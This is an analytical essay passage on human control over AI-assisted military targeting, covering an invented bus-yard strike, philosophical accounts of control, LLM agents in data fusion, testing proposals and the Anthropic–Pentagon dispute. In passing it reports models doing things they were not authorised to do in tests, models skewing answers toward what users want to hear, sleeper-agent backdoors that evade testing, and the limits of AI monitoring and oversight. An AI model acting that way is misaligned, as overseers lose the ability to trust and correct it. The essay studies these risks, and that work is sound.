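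The group listed three requirements for every individual attack. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information, including the target's surroundings, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and the reason this object was proposed as a target. Second, a person has to take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

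Article 36 was writing about armed robots, but the last item on that list fits planning software well. The officer who approves the strike on the bus yard takes a positive action and will have to answer for it, but doesn't know that the case for the strike rests on a report from last year. The attack therefore falls short of the 2013 standard.

The group's memo for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), describes a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but doesn't have meaningful control. The officer with the brief knows much more, but most of that knowledge came from the same software as the recommendation, so it gives the officer little help in questioning the recommendation.

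Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* objects that the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects, so this part of meaningful human control adds nothing. That is right for most of the information, but the law less clearly requires an attacker to know why a program proposed one target rather than another.

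Article 36 had written of control over individual attacks, but people also soon shortened the phrase. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that without "over individual attacks" the phrase could also mean control over weapon systems or their critical functions. Like Directive 3000.09, a standard for weapon systems would probably leave out a planning program, but a strike the program helped plan is still an individual attack.

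### Tracking and tracing

The fullest philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic, for example, may see a very good reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to go. The failure to help comes from the person's own mind, but the phobia doesn't respond to the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to people and machines working together, which they treat as a single decision-making process, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

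Their tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must behave differently when those facts differ in a way that matters. They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labelled new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, but its good results on ordinary pictures hid this flaw.

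The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person needn't be present at the last step. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

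Both conditions apply to a planner that only recommends, since the account covers the people and the interfaces as well as the machine. The commander wants to stop missile launches and to avoid killing civilians. The planner's recommendation stayed the same even though the army had left the yard, so the planner failed the tracking condition on the fact that mattered most. But the officer is also part of the system, and if the officer would have spotted the bus company, the system as a whole would still have responded to it. A person at the last step improves tracking only if they would notice something the software misses. An officer who reads the software's four matching entries and glances at a picture of large vehicles adds very little.

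Tracking can also fail when a relevant reason is left out. The aircraft comparison in the Maven demonstrations leaves out civilian harm, so it would stay the same if ten more drivers slept in the yard.

The officer's approval makes it easy to find someone to blame, but the tracing condition requires a person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for what it does. Suppose the developers know that their model gives old reports as much weight as new ones, but assume that officers check the dates. The officers accept responsibility for the strike, but assume that the software has accounted for the dates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost this arrangement for autonomous weapons and conclude that nobody in it satisfies the condition. In their view, users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to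 make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

The account doesn't settle whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, and the authors accept that people will disagree about both. Meeting its two conditions also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets them, and is culpable because of it.

### Control that was never in one place

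Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed and talked with more than fifty people who work in or around targeting, thinks participants in the debate look for human control in the wrong place. In a post on the ICRC's law blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she describes a routine mission by a piloted F-16 to strike a military compound with a GPS-guided bomb on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Staff have already vetted the target, estimated the damage and chosen the weapon. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range, and presses the release switch at about the moment the aircraft's computer suggests. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

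This ordinary strike involves no AI, yet it would fail if meaningful control required the last person to judge the target. Ekelhof concludes that control in targeting is distributed among everyone who works on a target, and that perhaps no single decision outranks the others. She would ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations, reached the compatible conclusion from recent battlefield experience that focusing on the trigger pull will not protect civilians adequately.

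Ekelhof's argument defends the officer against one criticism, since it would be odd to demand that an officer using AI personally repeat analysis that no F-16 pilot ever did. But it also makes the final approval less reassuring. If the pilot's strike was under human control because analysts, lawyers and a commander had thought about the compound, then an armed force that has a model do the analysts' thinking loses some of that control, even if the pilot's role stays the same.

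The same difficulty affects an older argument by Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*. He held that armed forces could lawfully use even autonomous weapons in many situations, provided they followed a targeting process like NATO's and people made the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a person close to the moment of attack, but doubt that following such a process ensures that commanders understand the machine. Planning software raises a further problem because it is used early in the process, where Roorda relies on people to make the decisions.

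### Three options out of five

An invented example shows the difference between a free choice and a controlled outcome. A commander has until midnight to decide what to do about the walled yard and has five reasonable options. The scores below are what the commander would give all five after careful thought about factors such as the military gain, the danger to civilians and the doubt about who now uses the yard.

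| Course of action | Commander's score out of 100 | Does the model show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the workshop with a large weapon | 45 | Yes |
| Bomb the workshop with a small weapon | 60 | Yes |
| Hit the trucks when they are out on the road | 50 | Yes |
| Break up the access road so that trucks can't leave | 55 | No |
| Wait a day, keep a drone overhead, then decide | 80 | No |

Waiting scores highest because a repair takes about a week, and a day of watching would show whether missile trucks or buses come and go. The model shows three options and leaves waiting out. The commander considers them for an hour, under no pressure, and picks the small weapon. It is the best of the three, but it scores 20 points less than waiting, which the commander would have preferred. With these numbers, picking at random from all five options would score 58 on average, only slightly less than the commander's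 careful choice from three.

The option of waiting can be left out without anyone meaning to hide it. A planner asked for ways to strike the yard may return only strikes. The commander could refuse them all, but refusal alone wouldn't send a drone to watch the yard in the meantime.

In other cases, the reason to wait is not in the targeting data. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gives the hypothetical example of a lawful strike on an enemy commander who is also in secret ceasefire talks. Under British doctrine, the legal adviser addresses whether forces could strike, and the policy adviser addresses whether they should. A program without information about the talks can answer only part of the policy adviser's question. The commentary also mentions a "triage trap", in which the software's sorting determines which options a commander sees.

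Commanders may not notice when information is missing. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat the rest as if it didn't exist. They think this helps explain why reviewers go along with lists of targets generated by AI. The finding comes from general psychology, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how strongly that mechanism affects trained commanders.

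The example suggests that a commander lacks control when the outcome would have changed if the model had proposed something different, and the commander could not have noticed. Both conditions are necessary. Good advice from a human deputy also changes outcomes, and nobody thinks a commander loses control by listening to it. An omission the commander can't detect may also be harmless. Leaving out the plan to break up the access road, for instance, would not have changed the outcome, because the commander would have ranked it below the small weapon.

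The wording must be more precise before anyone can use it. "Something different" must mean something a competent planner might have proposed, since almost any outcome would change if the model returned nonsense and the commander believed it. "Noticed" must mean noticed before release, with the time and tools the commander actually had. A commander who always asks "what happens if we wait?" passes easily in this example. Noticing that a model has left out a target, or a doubt about a report, is much harder because no standard question would reveal the omission.

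Amoroso and colleagues propose their own requirement for decision-support software. People must be able to assess whether its inferences are true, form well-informed judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. Where time pressure or orders prevent this, they call the result a "procedural façade of control". A commander who met this requirement would catch the old report about the yard. But the requirement as worded concerns what the software shows, so a commander could meet every part of it for all three options without ever thinking of the fifth.

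It is also hard to say who is responsible for a bad menu of strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a philosophical case in which a captain tells a visitor called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and will shoot all of them if Jim refuses. On one reading, the responsibility traces back to the captain, because he designed the choice. A language model isn't a person who could bear such responsibility, so it would have to fall on whoever bought the planner, set it to return three strikes, or let it run without asking which options it had left out.

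### Davidovic on agents that build the picture

In the menu example, a person at least asked for options. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, considers AI agents that need much less direction. She is mainly concerned with data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Her claim covers only agents built on language models, and only some of their uses. She accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using them.

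Her argument depends mostly on such agents taking over initiative and interpretation. In older systems, developers fix in advance when the software must consult a human, for example when its confidence falls below a set level. An agent can instead send another drone to look, or go ahead at a lower confidence level because its memory holds an earlier case in which tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle. Even if a developer writes a rule about when to consult a person, a language model may have to interpret it.

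An AI agent also interprets the evidence. Davidovic imagines a drone that shows four vehicles, a patrol that reports a "small" convoy, and an intercepted message about fuel that implies a different number. Older software might average the figures or discard one, while an agent might treat the mismatch as a clue. A commander can also ask the agent in plain language to find the truck carrying a hostage, and it might choose one because three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes. The agent could be right, and faster than any analyst, but the commander would have had no part in deciding that a patch of blue was good evidence.

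The agent also breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events change, and what it stores from earlier tasks affects how it handles later ones. The same request may therefore produce different results at different times, and an observer may struggle to tell whether the difference came from better information or a mistake.

Davidovic argues that human judgement must at least be a key part of an ordinary explanation of the outcome. Davidovic adds that data fusion and intelligence analysis are often the main reason forces struck one target and not another. On this view, if an AI agent does that work, the person who approves the strike no longer supplies a key part of the explanation, so the usual demand for human judgement isn't met.

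The second step is the easiest to accept. Anyone asked why the bomb fell on a bus company would mention the mistaken belief about the yard before the officer's signature. The third step is more doubtful, because an explanation can have several key parts. The yard was hit because a commander gave priority to missile repair, an agent classed the yard as a depot, and an officer didn't ask how old the report was. Davidovic replies that agents process the commander's intentions as well as the data. This is a serious point about agents that set their own sub-goals, but it has less force against software that answers one analyst's question and lists its sources.

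### The objections she answers

Davidovic considers the objection that people also exercise judgement earlier, when they choose the agent's tools, train it and test it. Many current proposals count this judgement as part of human control. An article in Just Security, for example, describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators over the whole life of a system. Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide every step, but thinks that at some point their judgement is too far removed from the outcome. When an agent rewrites its plan and draws on its own memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's will explain why it picked this yard.

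Davidovic's reply is convincing when the agent has wide freedom, but less so when developers have narrowed that freedom, for example by making the agent date every claim and stop when its newest source is over a month old. In that case, a human judgement made months earlier would explain why the yard never reached the officer. This is compatible with one of her own proposals, which is to build parts of the agent's control software so that no language model interprets them.

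Another objection is that people can govern agents by overseeing them, either live or afterwards. She takes it seriously, but answers that no human could follow the volume of processing in real time, so another AI system would have to do the monitoring. The people overseeing that system would then judge whether it was monitoring well, which is a different question from whether the yard is a depot and needs different training. She leaves open whether this arrangement could be enough.

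She may be too pessimistic about checking single results, because checking an answer can be far quicker than finding it. A person can open the three records behind one claim and see that they all repeat an old report, without following the agent's ten thousand steps. But to discover that the agent passed over a better target, or dropped a report that pointed to a bus company, someone has to search the material again, which is the work the agent was meant to save. People can therefore oversee what an agent puts forward more easily than what it leaves out.

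The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but withholds video evidence of an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. We would explain the error by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the charge.

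The analogy fits the bus yard, where the missing date corresponds to the hidden alibi. It also applies to armed forces without any AI, since human analysts have always selected what commanders see. But if Ekelhof is right about distributed control, using AI makes a difference, because the police officer in the analogy is a person. Investigators can question the officer about the alibi and punish the officer for hiding it, and even a bad selection was an exercise of human judgement. When an AI agent selects the information, the commander may be no worse informed, but one fewer step in the organisation's process involves human judgement.

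Davidovic doesn't expect governments to ban these agents. She wants them to stop treating a nominal human sign-off as a safeguard, develop better tests and technical oversight, and limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

### Supporting the kill chain and controlling it

Retired American commanders tend to draw the line elsewhere. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. He is concerned with whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in selecting targets. In his experience, staff collected huge amounts of information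 and left much of it unused for lack of analysts.

There is a good case for this position. A person with the authority to refuse can stop a strike that is visibly wrong, whoever or whatever proposed it. Commanders have never judged every earlier step, so no air campaign in history would meet a standard that required it. Votel's point is also a reply to the menu example. A tired human staff may also leave out the option of waiting, or never open the report that mentions buses, and a program that reads everything might put both in front of the commander. A fair comparison would set the program's menu against the one that people would have produced in the same time.

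But "support" describes the software's formal role, which is a poor guide to its influence. In the menu example, the model only supports the commander, who may refuse everything it proposes, yet its choice of what to show still leads to a loss of 20 points. Task & Purpose also reports a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that American forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the war on Iran. That statement could be true whether the AI sorted a list people had drawn up or drew up most of the list itself, and either would count as support.

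The War on the Rocks commentary takes a middle position, accepting that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at the speed AI allows, but proposing to use AI to strengthen oversight. For instance, a second system could constantly challenge the first one's recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. In the menu example, the second system might well recommend waiting. It would help less if both systems relied on one old report. The commentary also concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

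Deptula and Davidovic may disagree more about the facts than about the standard. Both want human judgement to shape the use of force. He thinks a commander who receives AI support can still exercise that judgement, but she thinks a commander who receives an agent's finished picture often can't. Neither measures how often commanders given such a picture find out what it left out.

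## Testing the model and settling the terms of its use

An armed force could measure this before a war by giving commanders pictures with known gaps and counting how many they find. It also has to decide which tasks the model may do, which records and tools it may reach, who tests it, and what would make the force stop using it. The officer who later approves a strike may have had no part in these decisions.

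*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a report by Probasco, Toner and colleagues from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a clearly defined scope for each system, good training for its users, and attention to biased data and excessive trust in the output. In light of the war on Iran, *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the think tank IAPS, calls for a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each strike that such software supports. It also recommends more research on reliability and security, purchasing standards, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff.

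### Tasks, records and tools

In the depot example, a model could summarise the reports on one yard, rank forty yards by importance, or propose how to strike one of them. An analyst can check the summary by reading the reports. Checking the ranking requires knowing something about all forty yards, and nobody has a correct ranking to compare it with. This is a reason to limit the model to summaries, but ranking saves far more time and, as Votel pointed out, staff otherwise leave much of the material unread.

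A force could also let the model add material but not remove it. The model might flag any yard worth checking and attach any report that casts doubt on a target, but only an analyst could close a folder or drop a yard from the list. Staff would have more to read, but they would still have the analysts' own list if the model overlooked something.

Access to records involves a similar trade-off. A model that can read everything might find the bus company's registration, but it might also rely on the outdated report or something the enemy planted. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that adversaries could feed such systems false sensor data. A smaller, approved collection is easier to test, but whoever chooses its contents may leave out the registration.

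The most cautious rule for tools is that the model may only read. Its mistakes then stay on a screen until a person acts on them. A model that could redirect a drone might find out within an hour who uses the yard, but the drone would have to stop watching something else. A compromise is to let the model request the drone but require a person's approval.

Whichever rule a force chooses, withholding the access would be safer than telling the model not to use it. Developers reported in 2026 that, in tests, some of their models had done things they were not authorised to do. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These tests are a reason not to rely on instructions alone, although they did not involve targeting software.

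### Testing the model together with its users

The best public description of how the Pentagon tests a language model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before anyone could use it in operations. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with human responses and with baselines for the model. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, and that independence is valuable. However, the ruling's description doesn't mention target folders or give any scores.

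Rosen and Anderson-Samways list failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models, and testers could check for several of them. A model may skew its answers towards what users want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm when a higher figure would complicate the mission. Testers could submit the same folder twice, once with a note that the commander is eager to strike, and compare the two estimates of civilian harm. A model may also learn to favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm. Testers could detect this by comparing its ranking of targets with one by experienced planners.

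Testing works less well against what researchers call a sleeper agent, a model that someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears. Testers who don't know the trigger may never set it off. Controlling who can alter the model probably matters more for this threat than adding test questions. The memo says these failures could plausibly affect military systems but doesn't estimate how often they would.

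Even thorough tests of a model on its own would not show what happens when people use it. Suppose two models each write briefs on 100 possible targets. Model A misidentifies ten, but its mistakes are crude and officers catch eight of them. Model B misidentifies only five, but its briefs are so persuasive that officers catch one. A test of the models alone would favour B, with 95 correct briefs against 90. In use, officers would miss four wrong targets with B and two with A.

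To find out whether officers do the task better with the model's help, testers would have to give some officers the model and others the same material without it. They would plant known errors, such as a report from before the army left the yard, and record how many wrong targets each group approves, how many valid ones it rejects, and how long it takes. They would need to count rejections because officers with algorithm aversion would look very safe if only wrong approvals counted. The Pentagon's evaluators compared Claude's responses with a person's, which can show whether the model matches a person at a task but not whether a person does the task better with its help.

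Such tests take trained staff away from other work. They may also overstate how well officers check plans in real operations, because officers know that an exercise can contain planted errors and will probably check more carefully than they would at the end of a long night. The share of errors they catch is therefore better read as an upper limit. But if officers miss the old report even when they are looking for mistakes, that would be strong evidence against relying on their approval.

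Pentagon policy doesn't consistently require this kind of involvement from users. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office that compared the department's weapons testing with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, and collect feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon's rules for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but its rules for most large weapons programmes largely did not. The department fully accepted seven of the review's thirteen recommendations. The Navy rejected one that would have required test plans to formalise continuing input from users, arguing that its policy already involves fleet operators in test design.

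### Retesting and withdrawal

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, argued in a March 2026 memo that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But according to the court record, a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after another round of evaluation.

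The planning system can change while the model stays the same. Palantir might alter the instructions the model receives with each question, or an intelligence agency might connect a new archive. If the archive contains thousands of undated reports, the same question about the yard could produce a worse answer the next morning. Testers would miss such changes if they retested only when a new model arrived.

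A force could repeat every test after every change, which would be thorough but so slow that staff might put off useful repairs. It could instead test the system automatically after each change on a few hundred solved cases, including some like the bus yard, and repeat the tests with officers only when the model or its tasks change. The automatic tests would take little effort, but developers could gradually tune the system to pass them, so testers would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

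An independent military test office can retest the model more impartially than the supplier or the command that uses it, if the office has enough people and the authority to stop a deployment. The supplier knows the model best but wants to keep the contract, and the command knows the work but may have come to depend on the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing now, because a Pentagon team has not yet finished the standard method for assessing AI models that Congress ordered it to write.

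The force should decide what would justify withdrawing the model before deploying it. Otherwise, people who need the system that night will be deciding whether a failure is serious enough to withdraw it. Possible triggers include a wrong identification that passed every check, a fall in the share of planted errors that officers catch, or any use of a tool without permission. A strict rule might remove a useful system over one mistake that human staff would also have made. Suspending only the task that failed, such as ranking, would be less disruptive, provided that staff can still do that task themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people may lose this ability if they defer to the software for long enough.

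### The Government Accountability Office review

The office's October 2026 review of ten AI projects gives some idea of how prepared the Pentagon is to do this. KJZZ reported that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. That may be a good sign, since teams that look for risks tend to find them. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, which is more worrying because a force that doesn't monitor a system may not learn of a reason to withdraw it.

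The review also looked at the offices that are supposed to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. The auditors recommended a formal charter for the council and enough staff for the office that runs it. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

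This evidence has limits. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected projects, and the officials who answered were describing their own work. Neither KJZZ nor Military Times names the projects, so a reader can't tell whether any uses a language model to plan strikes. The findings also concern whether projects followed procedure, which doesn't establish whether they would identify targets accurately.

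Hegseth has argued that the paperwork is a danger. In a January speech, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the "impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Delay can lead to deaths if a better system would have prevented a bad strike. But comparing the harm from delay with the harm from errors requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong, which requires testing.

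### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a different kind of limit, one that the supplier writes into the contract. The company's military terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", but allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. After eighteen months of vetting, officials granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place.

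In autumn 2025, while the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might remove that objection. The company's objection on surveillance would grow stronger as models improved, because it rests on the argument that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

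The government's strongest argument was that a supplier should not decide how the military lawfully uses AI. Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, and later accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander could rely on a tool under those conditions. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

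This is a good argument for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. It is a less persuasive answer to his point about reliability, because a use can be lawful in principle and still be beyond what a particular model does well. A commander can't judge from a clause about legality whether the model is reliable enough for a particular use.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors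 from any commercial activity with the company.

### The designations in court

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March under two laws, so two courts could reach opposite results on the same facts. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language, writing that "we are very close here". Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

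The California case concerned a law on the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given no good reason to expect sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier.

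The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on buying technology, which covers the same kinds of risk from "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court there ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern, not hostile intent, and accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

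The majority's reasoning depends partly on what testing can establish. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, but that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The Pentagon's evaluations before deployment are meant to catch unwanted changes of this kind, but they can miss hidden behaviour, so the concern has some basis. It also applies to any company whose model the Pentagon can't fully inspect, so replacing Claude with another language model doesn't remove the problem. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

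On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the California injunction blocks the broader restrictions, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

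### Removing Claude and choosing its replacements

The Pentagon missed its own late-August deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson saying in October that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence work the week before the announcement. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays their account that analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. These reports resemble the kind of brief that hid the old report in the bus-yard example.

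Michael described the change more narrowly on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he was asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and said it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain, or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer doesn't rule out other uses, although he may have been speaking loosely.

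Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown analyst and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay shows how hard such a model is to remove once it is part of other systems. Officials objected to the supplier's terms and could accept using the model while they replaced it. If they had found that Claude regularly misidentified targets, taking about seven months to remove it would have been far more dangerous. They would have needed a way to switch off the affected function at once.

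A fast replacement also leaves less time for testing. By June, the Pentagon was trying out models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration as fast-tracked. Staff could reuse the tests they had run on Claude, but they would need new results for its successors. Officers who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn where the new models did.

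The companies that signed the May agreements for classified networks include OpenAI, Google and Oracle, according to ExecutiveGov. Hegseth's January order implies that their contracts allow any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that its agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. He added that the department already reflected both principles in law and policy. By his description, OpenAI's limits largely restate existing rules, while Anthropic wanted its limits to hold even if the law allowed more.

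OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just won the work Anthropic was losing, but the effect of such a layer does depend on whether it can block a request. The monitoring on the government version of Claude only recorded a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

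### What a ban on autonomous weapons leaves open

Neither side's terms would have prevented the strike on the bus company. An officer's approval would mean the strike was not autonomous warfare, even if a model had classified the yard as a repair depot and proposed bombing it. Anthropic did not object to this kind of work in general. When Michael complained that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic's ban would also allow an agent to choose which yards to investigate, assemble the evidence and write the only three options, as long as a person had to approve one.

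Even where the ban applied, Anthropic could not have enforced it, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and nothing in the software enforced the contract. If staff approved an agent's targets so quickly that the approval meant nothing, the company would probably learn of it from the press.

Amodei's reason for banning autonomous attacks also applies to attacks that a person approves. He thought Claude made too many mistakes to attack without a person, which assumes that a person would catch enough of them. Approval is a substantial safeguard if officers catch eight mistakes in ten, but if they catch one in five, as with Model B, they would approve most of the model's errors, whether or not anyone calls the system autonomous.

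The Pentagon could deal with this in its contracts without giving a supplier any say over operations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon buy only decision-support software that resists manipulation and reliably follows its users' intent. They also suggest requiring readable records of the model's reasoning. They want those records to show accurately how the model reached its answer, which no buyer can easily verify. A requirement to link every claim about a target to a dated source would be easier to check. An officer who followed the link for the bus yard would find a report from the previous year.

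## Checking the records the model works from

A target record contains claims that different people made at different times, and a model that condenses it into a paragraph can easily leave out the dates. A link to a dated source helps only if someone opens it and knows what the date refers to.

### How a target record ages

The record on the depot might include its name and coordinates, a category such as "missile repair", the unit that uses it, the points a weapon should hit, photographs, and references to the reports behind each entry. If the army moves out, the coordinates stay correct but the category becomes false, and it remains in the record until somebody notices and changes it.

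Each claim also has two dates that are easy to confuse: when a person or sensor last observed the thing, and when staff last edited the entry. An invented record for the bus yard might look like this:

| Claim | Last observation | Last edit |
|---|---|---|
| The yard is a repair depot for missile launchers | 14 months ago | 3 weeks ago |
| Large vehicles use the yard | Yesterday | Yesterday |
| The workshop is empty at night | None; an analyst assumed it | 3 weeks ago |
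| No protected site lies next door | 2 years ago | 3 weeks ago |

An analyst who edited the record three weeks ago may have just corrected a spelling, but a planner who sees only the edit dates would think that nothing in the record is more than three weeks old.

A language model can make this worse. Given a report that someone saw launchers under repair last spring, it may write that the yard "is a repair depot", as if the old observation were still current. If two later reports copied the first, the model may count the three as separate sources. If it mentions the old report in the same sentence as yesterday's picture, the reader may assume that both are recent. Human analysts make these mistakes too, and there is no public information on how often the models in targeting software make them.

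### What a reviewer has to look up

Checking the date and source of each claim means tracing it back to the original observation and checking whether other claims rest on the same observation. For the bus yard, this would show that the four matching entries rest on only two independent observations, a report from last year and a recent picture of large vehicles.

The latest image of a site can fit a bus company as well as a missile unit, so on its own it can seem to confirm a belief that was true when staff formed it but no longer is. A reviewer would learn more by comparing it with an older image, because a new gate or a row of painted parking bays suggests that someone else has moved in.

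The reviewer should also compare the location with the no-strike list. A match is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the lack of one means much less, because the list also depends on someone noticing the school or clinic and entering it, possibly from the same old survey.

Notes in unconnected systems are the hardest to check, because a reviewer has no reason to suspect that a particular note exists. Somebody has to search each system separately or call the analysts who follow that town. A model could search quickly, but only in the systems it can reach.

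### The school in Minab

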